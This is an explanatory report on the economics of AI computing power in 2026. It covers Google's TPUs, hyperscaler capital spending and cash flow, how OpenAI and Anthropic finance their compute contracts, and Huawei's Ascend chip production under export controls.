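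Google has designed seven generations of TPUs with Broadcom since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). TSMC manufactures them. The seventh generation, Ironwood, peaks at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2.3 H100e, and carries 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

Designing a chip has a high upfront cost, so it only makes financial sense for a company that needs a very large number of them. If a design costs $1 billion, it adds $1,250 to the cost of each chip when spread over 800,000 chips, but $50,000 when spread over 20,000, and at that smaller volume the company would do better to buy from Nvidia. A company that needs enough chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and can design the chip to suit its own models.

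A company that can use other chips can also bargain harder with Nvidia. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that Google's TPUs have such a large cost advantage that customers gain from adopting them even before using them, presumably because Nvidia has to offer better prices to a customer who could leave. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also design their own chips, but Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. TSMC makes all of these chips, so designing them reduces the companies' dependence on Nvidia but not on Taiwan.

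Google owned 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs (Epoch AI gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million). *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e, about half the TPU compute Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

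Broadcom shipped Ironwood chips in large numbers to both Google and Anthropic between May and July, and Anthropic overtook Google as Broadcom's largest customer, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026). Adding all of Broadcom's shipments to Google's 5 million would therefore overstate what Google owns now. Google also sells complete TPU systems to outside customers. These sales bring in cash, but they supply chips to companies that compete with Google's own AI laboratory.

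The next generation of TPUs has already begun to ship. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called the TPU v8i comparable to Nvidia's Rubin or better. Tan has a commercial interest in the chip, and how the two compare depends heavily on the workload.

### Capital expenditure by company

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. These are the latest figures for calendar years, except where the table gives fiscal years:

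| Company | 2025 | 2026, company guidance | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | About $220 billion | "Meaningfully more" than in 2026 |
| Alphabet | About $91 billion | $195–205 billion | A significant increase |
| Microsoft | About $115 billion | $170 billion | Faster spending in the first half; no figure for the year |
| Meta | About $72 billion | $135–145 billion | No guidance |
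| Oracle | No comparable figure | None for the calendar year; analysts' totals imply about $65 billion | Spending to peak in the fiscal years ending in May 2027 and May 2028 |

Amazon's figures for 2025 and 2026 come from D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), and its remark about 2027 comes from CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) gives Alphabet's guidance, and Alphabet's 2025 total can be calculated from Rijo's quarterly figures and growth rates. Meta's range for 2026 is in its own results (Meta, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026) reports that Meta no longer gives guidance beyond the current year.

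The 2025 figures for Microsoft and Meta are approximate. *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) reported in February that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, some 60% more than in 2025. That implies a 2025 total of roughly $406 billion, and subtracting the other three companies' spending gives Microsoft's figure. Meta's figure is derived from the same article, which described $135 billion as an increase of 87%.

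By October the four companies had raised their planned spending for 2026 to between $720 billion and $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion by then. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) attributes the cut to late deliveries of computing capacity that Microsoft rents from other companies.

Published totals for the industry vary much more than this, partly because they cover different companies. Barron's (2026), which included Oracle, put the 2026 total at $799 billion by adding analysts' estimates for the second half to the $330 billion already spent. The research firm TrendForce put it at $957 billion for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. For 2027, Barron's gives a total of more than $1 trillion and TrendForce more than $1.5 trillion.

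Differences in fiscal years also make spending figures hard to compare. Microsoft's year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so an estimate for "fiscal 2027" covers spending that began in the middle of 2026. People also mistake analysts' estimates for company guidance. Several articles mention spending of $300 billion for Alphabet in 2027, but Alphabet has given no number, and the figure is close to the analysts' average of $301 billion.

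The companies also treat leases differently. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. Microsoft includes new finance leases in its capex, which is why late deliveries from other companies reduced its forecast. Meta includes only its repayments on these leases in each period. Alphabet's figure is its purchases of property and equipment. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites. The table is good enough to show how fast spending is growing, but a gap of $10 billion or $20 billion between two companies may come from differences in accounting.

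### Spending more than the businesses bring in

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capex. It turned negative at Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). In the third quarter Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on capex, leaving it $9.1 billion short. Meta was $2.1 billion short. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, but it was $42.4 billion short after capex, compared with a surplus of $14.8 billion a year earlier.

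Alphabet still reported a quarterly profit of $26.2 billion. A company pays for a server upfront but, when calculating profit, spreads the cost over the server's useful life as depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was only $8.4 billion in the quarter, less than a sixth of its capex. Depreciation on the new equipment will rise and reduce profits for years, even if Alphabet stops buying.

Part of Alphabet's shortfall was temporary, because the company paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter and built up its stock of TPU systems for sale. But without the fine it would still have been almost $4 billion short, and it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan.

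In June, Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It sold another $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, in addition to the notes, and bought none back. Alphabet already has $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), but its purchase commitments are more than three times as large, which may explain why it wants more.

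Meta has created a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Oracle, which is much smaller than the other four, has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year. Microsoft is in the best position. It had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter, about $10 billion more than analysts expected, partly because of the late deliveries.

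Alphabet's shares fell 12% on 29 October, their worst day ever, and Amazon's fell as much as 7% after it published its results that evening. Microsoft's rose 2.6% in late trading after it published its own. Cash was only one reason for these moves. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and one fund manager told clients of fears that AI was taking business away from search. If that is right, AI is shrinking the business that pays for Google's chips, which is a more serious problem than one bad quarter.

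One analyst expects the gap to grow. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a projection that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate in cash. The spending figure already looks low, because the four would spend about $2.2 trillion if they kept to their 2026 level for three years. How much they would have to borrow depends on how fast their cloud revenue grows.

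### Is it a bubble?

People who call this a bubble point first to its scale. In February, 21 large American companies, including the biggest carmakers, railways, defence contractors and mobile networks as well as Exxon and Walmart, expected to spend a combined $180 billion in 2026, which is less than Amazon alone will spend. Day and Bang compare the boom to the telecoms bubble of the 1990s and the railway building of the 19th century. In both cases the technology turned out to be useful, but many investors lost their money because they had paid for too much of it too early. An analyst at Globlex Securities complained that Alphabet is asking investors to "underwrite a spending program before its return is visible".

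The hyperscalers appear unable to build fast enough for the customers they already have. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in a year, Microsoft's Azure 48% and AWS 39%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which would be more than 2 million a year, and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. Alphabet had $567.7 billion of revenue under contract at the end of September. Google and Microsoft even rent computers from other companies, which lowers their profit margins and would make little sense if many of their own computers were idle.

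There is convincing evidence of demand today, but it is unclear whether the customers will keep paying. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, told Barron's that the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that people are willing to pay for AI, and that these developers are the hyperscalers' customers. Both are also young companies that rely on money from investors, including some of the hyperscalers. Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic in one quarter of 2025. If the developers' sales disappointed, the hyperscalers might never receive part of the revenue they have under contract.

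A rough calculation suggests how much depends on the life of the equipment. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $158 billion more at an annual rate. Their owners spent roughly $525 billion on capex over those twelve months. If that spending supports the extra revenue for five years, it yields about $790 billion, which leaves some $265 billion for electricity, staff and interest. If it does so for only three years, it yields about $475 billion and doesn't even cover the equipment:

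$158 billion × 5 = $790 billion  
$158 billion × 3 = $474 billion

This comparison is unfair to the hyperscalers in some ways. Many of the buildings and chips they paid for this year have not earned anything yet, and others serve their own products, whose revenue the calculation excludes. But the comparison also favors them by assuming that rental prices will not fall as better chips arrive, and by attributing all growth in cloud revenue to new equipment, including growth unrelated to AI.

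How long the equipment lasts also matters for the country. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, describes some booms as "useful bubbles", in which investors lose money but society keeps the railways or the networks. AI data centres would leave less behind. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex now goes to short-lived assets such as processors, whereas a year earlier the share was half, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). After a crash the United States would still have the buildings and power connections, which take years to put in place, and, for a while, many cheap chips. But those chips would age quickly, and with less new investment the country's lead in compute could shrink within a few years.

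Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the hyperscalers' problem is financing more than demand. Their cloud businesses are profitable and growing fast, and the largest can still borrow. But they depend more on outside investors than they did a year ago, and a change in stock market sentiment could now slow their building.

### What the government controls

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but the federal government owns very little of it. Its strongest powers concern foreigners. It can refuse a licence to export chips, and since November that power has also covered foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Informal pressure can work too, as Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent suggests. Tariffs also give the government some influence over what servers cost and where companies make them.

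Within the United States, the companies make most of the decisions about computing power. Alphabet's managers choose how many TPUs go to frontier models, YouTube or Anthropic. Export rules can bar Google from serving a customer but can't force it to serve one, so a federal agency that wanted a large share of Google's chips would normally have to negotiate like any other buyer. The federal government also doesn't fully control how fast data centres are built, because states, towns and utilities make many of the decisions about power lines and land. Electricity shortages and local opposition have delayed several data centres.

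The government does not set the companies' budgets. Together, the five hyperscalers will spend about twenty times as much in 2026 as Congress set aside for chip factories in the CHIPS Act. If shareholders persuaded Alphabet and Amazon to cut their spending plans for 2027, American compute would grow more slowly. Export controls could still limit what China buys, but they would not replace the data centres that the two companies chose not to build.

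## How OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing power they do not own

OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models mostly on computers that belong to other companies. Neither started with an older business whose profits could pay for chips, as Google did. Yet each now expects to spend more on compute than all five hyperscalers will invest in 2026, although over many more years. These are their latest figures:

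| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Money from investors | $122 billion in early 2026, plus $11 billion so far in a new round | $141.1 billion by June 2026, plus about $79.4 billion from its stock market listing |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | About $1.5 trillion at the listing price |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
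| Future compute | $856 billion planned | $900.9 billion under contract |
| Suppliers include | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google | Broadcom, Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft |

### Private investors and suppliers

Start-ups usually first raise money by selling new shares to private investors in a series of rounds. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Other investors then brought the round to $122 billion. This valued the company at $852 billion and gave the new investors about 14% of it.

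In the autumn, OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The first $11 billion had arrived by 6 November. Investors in the wider round include American funds and a group from the United Arab Emirates.

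Some of the largest investors also sell compute to the companies they invest in. OpenAI announced investments from Amazon and Nvidia on the same day as a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia hardware for inference. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon has also offered Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with hardware expected to cost more than $20 billion.

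Amazon and Google also resell Claude to their cloud customers. These sales made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies develop competing models, and Anthropic warned investors that their interests may not match its own. It also warned that it would suffer if they raised their prices or cut its access to compute.

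### Borrowing through other companies

Lenders see Anthropic as fairly risky. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5%, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Many data centres for AI developers therefore depend on the credit of another company, which builds the site and rents it out.

Oracle finances and builds data centres for OpenAI. It has raised $20 billion, half by selling shares and half by borrowing, and says its OpenAI contract is now fully funded, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*. The two companies plan 4.5 gigawatts of new data centres in addition to their campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gets the capacity without borrowing for it, but depends on Oracle to build on time. In September Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside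 a company's control, over a campus in New Mexico meant for OpenAI. Environmental groups had opposed the project and regulatory setbacks had complicated its power supply, according to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*.

Developers also use private credit, meaning loans from investment firms instead of banks. Anthropic has used it to obtain Google's TPUs without buying them.

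### Revenue and the stock market

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Many of its customers are businesses that use Claude to write software. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that it spent at least $5.9 billion more on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. So Anthropic earns far more from its existing models than it spends running them, and it uses part of the difference to develop new ones.

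Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Demand had outgrown the computing power it had booked, so it spent $5 billion on compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to its financing agreements. Most such charges arise because investors' convertible notes become more valuable when Anthropic's value rises.

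OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue also grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its operating loss rose to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. The two companies have historically used different accounting methods, so their revenue figures are not fully comparable, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. For example, Anthropic treats its cloud partners' cut as an expense instead of subtracting it from revenue.

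Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering (IPO), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), although American share indexes were at seven-month lows. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

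### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much its customers will want. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said booking too little would send customers to competitors, while booking too much could leave the company unable to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible.

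Its largest contracts in its securities filings are these:

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Can Anthropic leave if it needs less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion over five-year leases | No |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121 billion by July 2033 | No |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | No |
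| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $45 billion by May 2033 | No |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $45 billion into 2033 | No, but it pays only for what Nscale delivers |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41 billion into 2034 | No, unless Lambda misses deadlines or breaks the contract |

Anthropic owes Google a minimum payment whether or not it uses the computers. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, the company told investors, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Its terms with Amazon are similar.

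Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute obligations, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue of $68 billion at an annual rate. If revenue grew by 47% again in the next quarter, its annual rate would nearly reach that average. But growth had already slowed from over 140% the quarter before, and Anthropic has other costs besides compute. The total also excludes an expected $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's chips and the AMD deal, because neither has a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

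Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing. Together with the new money, that would cover about two years of payments at the average rate, even with no revenue.

OpenAI has published less about its contracts than Anthropic has. It told investors in February that its compute would cost around $600 billion, then raised the estimate to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In that presentation, it expected to use up $278 billion of cash, less than it had previously forecast. These figures are plans, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's contracts.

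### The Broadcom leases, step by step

Anthropic's filing gave the price of its TPU leases with Broadcom but not the electrical power of the leased chips. InterCapital describes an April 2026 agreement under which Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 through 2031. We assume that the leases cover roughly this capacity. The match is not exact because some of the leased chips were already running in 2026, before deliveries under the agreement begin.

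An earlier deal between Anthropic and Google covered up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. At that ratio, 3.5 gigawatts would power about 3.5 million chips, or fewer if newer chips draw more power. The rent works out as follows:

$161.2 billion ÷ 5 years ≈ $32 billion a year  
$32 billion ÷ 3.5 gigawatts ≈ $9 billion a year for each gigawatt

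Anthropic would be paying almost half of its current revenue for these chips alone. Interest would be extra. So would buildings and electricity, because Anthropic installs leased chips in data centres that it rents separately. Running 3.5 gigawatts all year takes about 31 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $1.8 billion at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 6% of the rent on the chips.

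The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt to buy some of the chips before Anthropic starts paying rent on them. A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt may stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. In June, *Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, listed the planned debt as $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Broadcom promised to support the value of the chips behind the senior notes, so those lenders rely more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's. By August a second, similar deal was in preparation, and Forkast put the total at $71 billion.

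If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would still owe the rent, so its shareholders would take the first loss. The lenders would risk losing money only if Anthropic stopped paying. The vehicle would then have to lease or sell the chips to somebody else, probably for less, because a fall in demand for AI would also lower the price of used AI chips.

If that happened while the vehicle still owed $35.5 billion, and the chips sold for $20 billion, the lenders would be $15.5 billion short. If the B notes rank last, as is usual, their holders would lose all $4.5 billion, and Broadcom would have to pay the other $11 billion if its guarantee covers the whole gap. Broadcom would probably be losing new chip orders at the same time. Under their own contracts, Google and Amazon own the hardware and would be left with it.

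### Colossus 2, a site its developer owns

xAI owns its main computers. It built two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Together the sites had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceX was aiming to expand Colossus 2 alone to around 1.4 million. It was training its model Grok 5 there in May 2026, according to the passage from its listing documents that Willison (2026) reproduced.

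Owning the site means no cloud company can cut xAI off or raise its rent. But SpaceX has to pay for the chips upfront, regardless of demand for Grok. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, and it spent $7.7 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions. SpaceX can also turn to the stock market, where it raised $75 billion in June.

SpaceX now rents much of its compute to Anthropic, a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO* put the supply at 325,000 Nvidia chips, or about $5.30 per chip per hour. Some of the chips are newer than the H100, so this price isn't directly comparable with the $1.50 to $2.50 an hour that Anthropic paid per H100-equivalent in 2024, but Epoch AI suspects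 Anthropic is paying a large premium.

The companies have enlarged the deal since then. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing power, which it expects to happen in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than SpaceX's annualized spending on AI infrastructure in early 2026. But from early 2027 either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is paying for flexibility it doesn't have with Broadcom, and SpaceX would have to find another customer if Anthropic left.

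### Do circular deals inflate demand?

Critics call these arrangements circular because suppliers put money into developers and get some of it back as sales. If Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spent it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would report $30 billion of revenue and own part of OpenAI, but no outside customer would have paid anything. Investors who take the revenue as evidence of demand may then overvalue both companies, which makes it easier to raise money for the next deal. The arrangements also concentrate risk, since Amazon would lose both a shareholding and a large customer if OpenAI failed.

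Developers and their investors reply that people are paying for the models, and that the developers still don't have enough computing power. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. That claim is supported by the fact that Anthropic was willing to pay high prices for $5 billion of short-term capacity.

Most of the money that Amazon, Google and others invested in Anthropic cannot have gone back to them as payments for compute, because Anthropic hadn't spent it. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It had therefore spent only about $9 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources.

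Some of Anthropic's revenue is also circular. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Claude and have since pushed their staff towards in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds are less of a concern, because other businesses use Claude and pay for it.

The objection applies better to OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs, so investors had to cover the rest. Amazon and Nvidia had committed $80 billion of the $122 billion it raised in early 2026. OpenAI could not buy nearly as much compute with its customers' money alone. Anthropic's past spending looks sound by comparison, though its $900.9 billion of commitments depend on revenue it has yet to earn.

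### How much of the world's compute they use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used around 20% to 30%. It concluded that the three companies probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in total. It derived OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e from the company's disclosed power capacity, and used data on the Memphis sites for xAI. For Anthropic, it combined an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts with an estimate of 500,000 H100e for a single Amazon campus in Indiana.

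The percentages depend on how quickly data centres install new chips. Not all of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running yet. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 11%. If it takes six months, 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 14%. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory may have used another 15% or so, but Epoch AI is less sure because both share chips with their parent companies' other products.

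OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. A company can outgrow the total for a while by renting chips that would otherwise go to someone else, but not forever. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic starting at a combined 20% and both keeping up fourfold growth:

after 2.5 years: 20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%  
after 5 years: 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

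From then on they could grow hardly any faster than the world's stock of chips. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to deliver about four times as many H100 equivalents each year as the year before. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would still have to triple annually. If it started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI itself says, more cautiously, that spending would have to more than double each year, which it considers possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

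The slowdown could come sooner if investors lose patience, and OpenAI's smaller autumn funding round suggests that some already have doubts. Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips for years, each generation of chips would do more for the same money, and researchers could keep training new models on the computers they already rent.

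## Huawei's AI chips and the limits of Chinese production

Chinese developers cannot rent chips as freely as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so China's position depends partly on how much computing power it can make for itself. Huawei, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment, supplies much of that power with its Ascend chips. It has long been able to design such chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former State Department official Chris McGuire recalls that in 2019 Huawei had, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world. TSMC manufactured that chip until American export controls ended the arrangement, and Huawei now has to rely on Chinese factories with older machines.

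### Printing a chip without EUV

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the processor of Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, on a process called N+3. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet ones. The best of these shine their light through a film of water and can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure, but the tightest layers of a 7-nanometre-class chip need lines about 40 nanometres apart.

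SMIC makes up the difference by patterning the same layer more than once. The simplest method divides the lines between two masks, each carrying every other line. The foundry prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again and prints the second set in the gaps. Another method needs only one exposure. The foundry prints widely spaced lines, covers their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines. The film stays behind, leaving two lines for every one the machine printed. Doing this again gives four.

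Each round adds coating, etching and cleaning, and in the first method the new pattern must align with the old one to within a few nanometres. The layer takes longer to make, costs more, and more can go wrong. The process still works. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's NXT:1980 machines, which China could still import at the time, can print 7-nanometre-class chips and probably finer ones if somebody pays for the slow production and the waste.

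According to a September report on Huawei by Epoch AI (2026), SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. SMIC plans denser processes, but so does TSMC, and Epoch AI expects the twofold difference to last until at least 2030.

The other cost is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to catch one, and the yield falls exponentially with the area. Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the same density of defects gives these yields for larger ones:

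400 mm²: 0.70^(400/137) ≈ 35%  
665 mm²: 0.70^(665/137) ≈ 18%  
800 mm²: 0.70^(800/137) ≈ 12%

This is probably why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies than its predecessor. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 joins two of about 400. At the yields above, SMIC would get twice as much working silicon from each wafer. The 70% is an assumption, and Huawei may be able to rescue some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts, but smaller dies would still give more working silicon per wafer.

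Smaller dies also hold fewer arithmetic units. The 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On paper, the 950 is also weaker than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, McGuire (2025) took this step backwards as a possible sign that Chinese foundries were struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier chips.

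### The stockpile behind the 2025 chips

Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in violation of the export controls. A 910C takes two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for up to 1.45 million chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo.

The memory in Huawei's AI chips was foreign too. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought China's total to about 13 million stacks. Each Huawei 910C uses eight, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

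Huawei's production of around 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do alone. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the last of the stockpiled foreign parts to go into chips in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. Chinese chipmakers already pay several times the normal price for high-bandwidth memory on the grey market, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

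### One processor with two kinds of memory

Huawei has designed the 950 around this shortage. It sells the same processor in two versions:

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB, probably not true HBM | 144 GB or 96 GB of HBM |
| Memory speed | 1.6 terabytes a second | 4 terabytes a second |
| Best suited to | Reading a user's request | Writing the answer; training |
| On sale | Early 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
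| Price in September 2026 | Over 80,000 yuan ($12,000) | Over 250,000 yuan ($37,500) |

The 950PR and 950DT suit different stages of inference. A model first reads the whole request at once, so the chip can use each number it fetches from memory to process many words. Arithmetic speed is the limit at this stage, and slow memory does little harm. The model then writes its answer one word at a time, and the chip has to fetch the numbers again for each word. If that takes 40 gigabytes each time, the 950PR's memory can deliver it 40 times a second and the 950DT's 100 times. Serving many users together lets them share each fetch, but the faster memory keeps its advantage.

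Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, the type in phones and laptops, which Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei has not disclosed who makes the memory. The card that went on sale fell short of Huawei's roadmap. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that it has 112 gigabytes of memory, 1.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and about 22% less computing power than planned.

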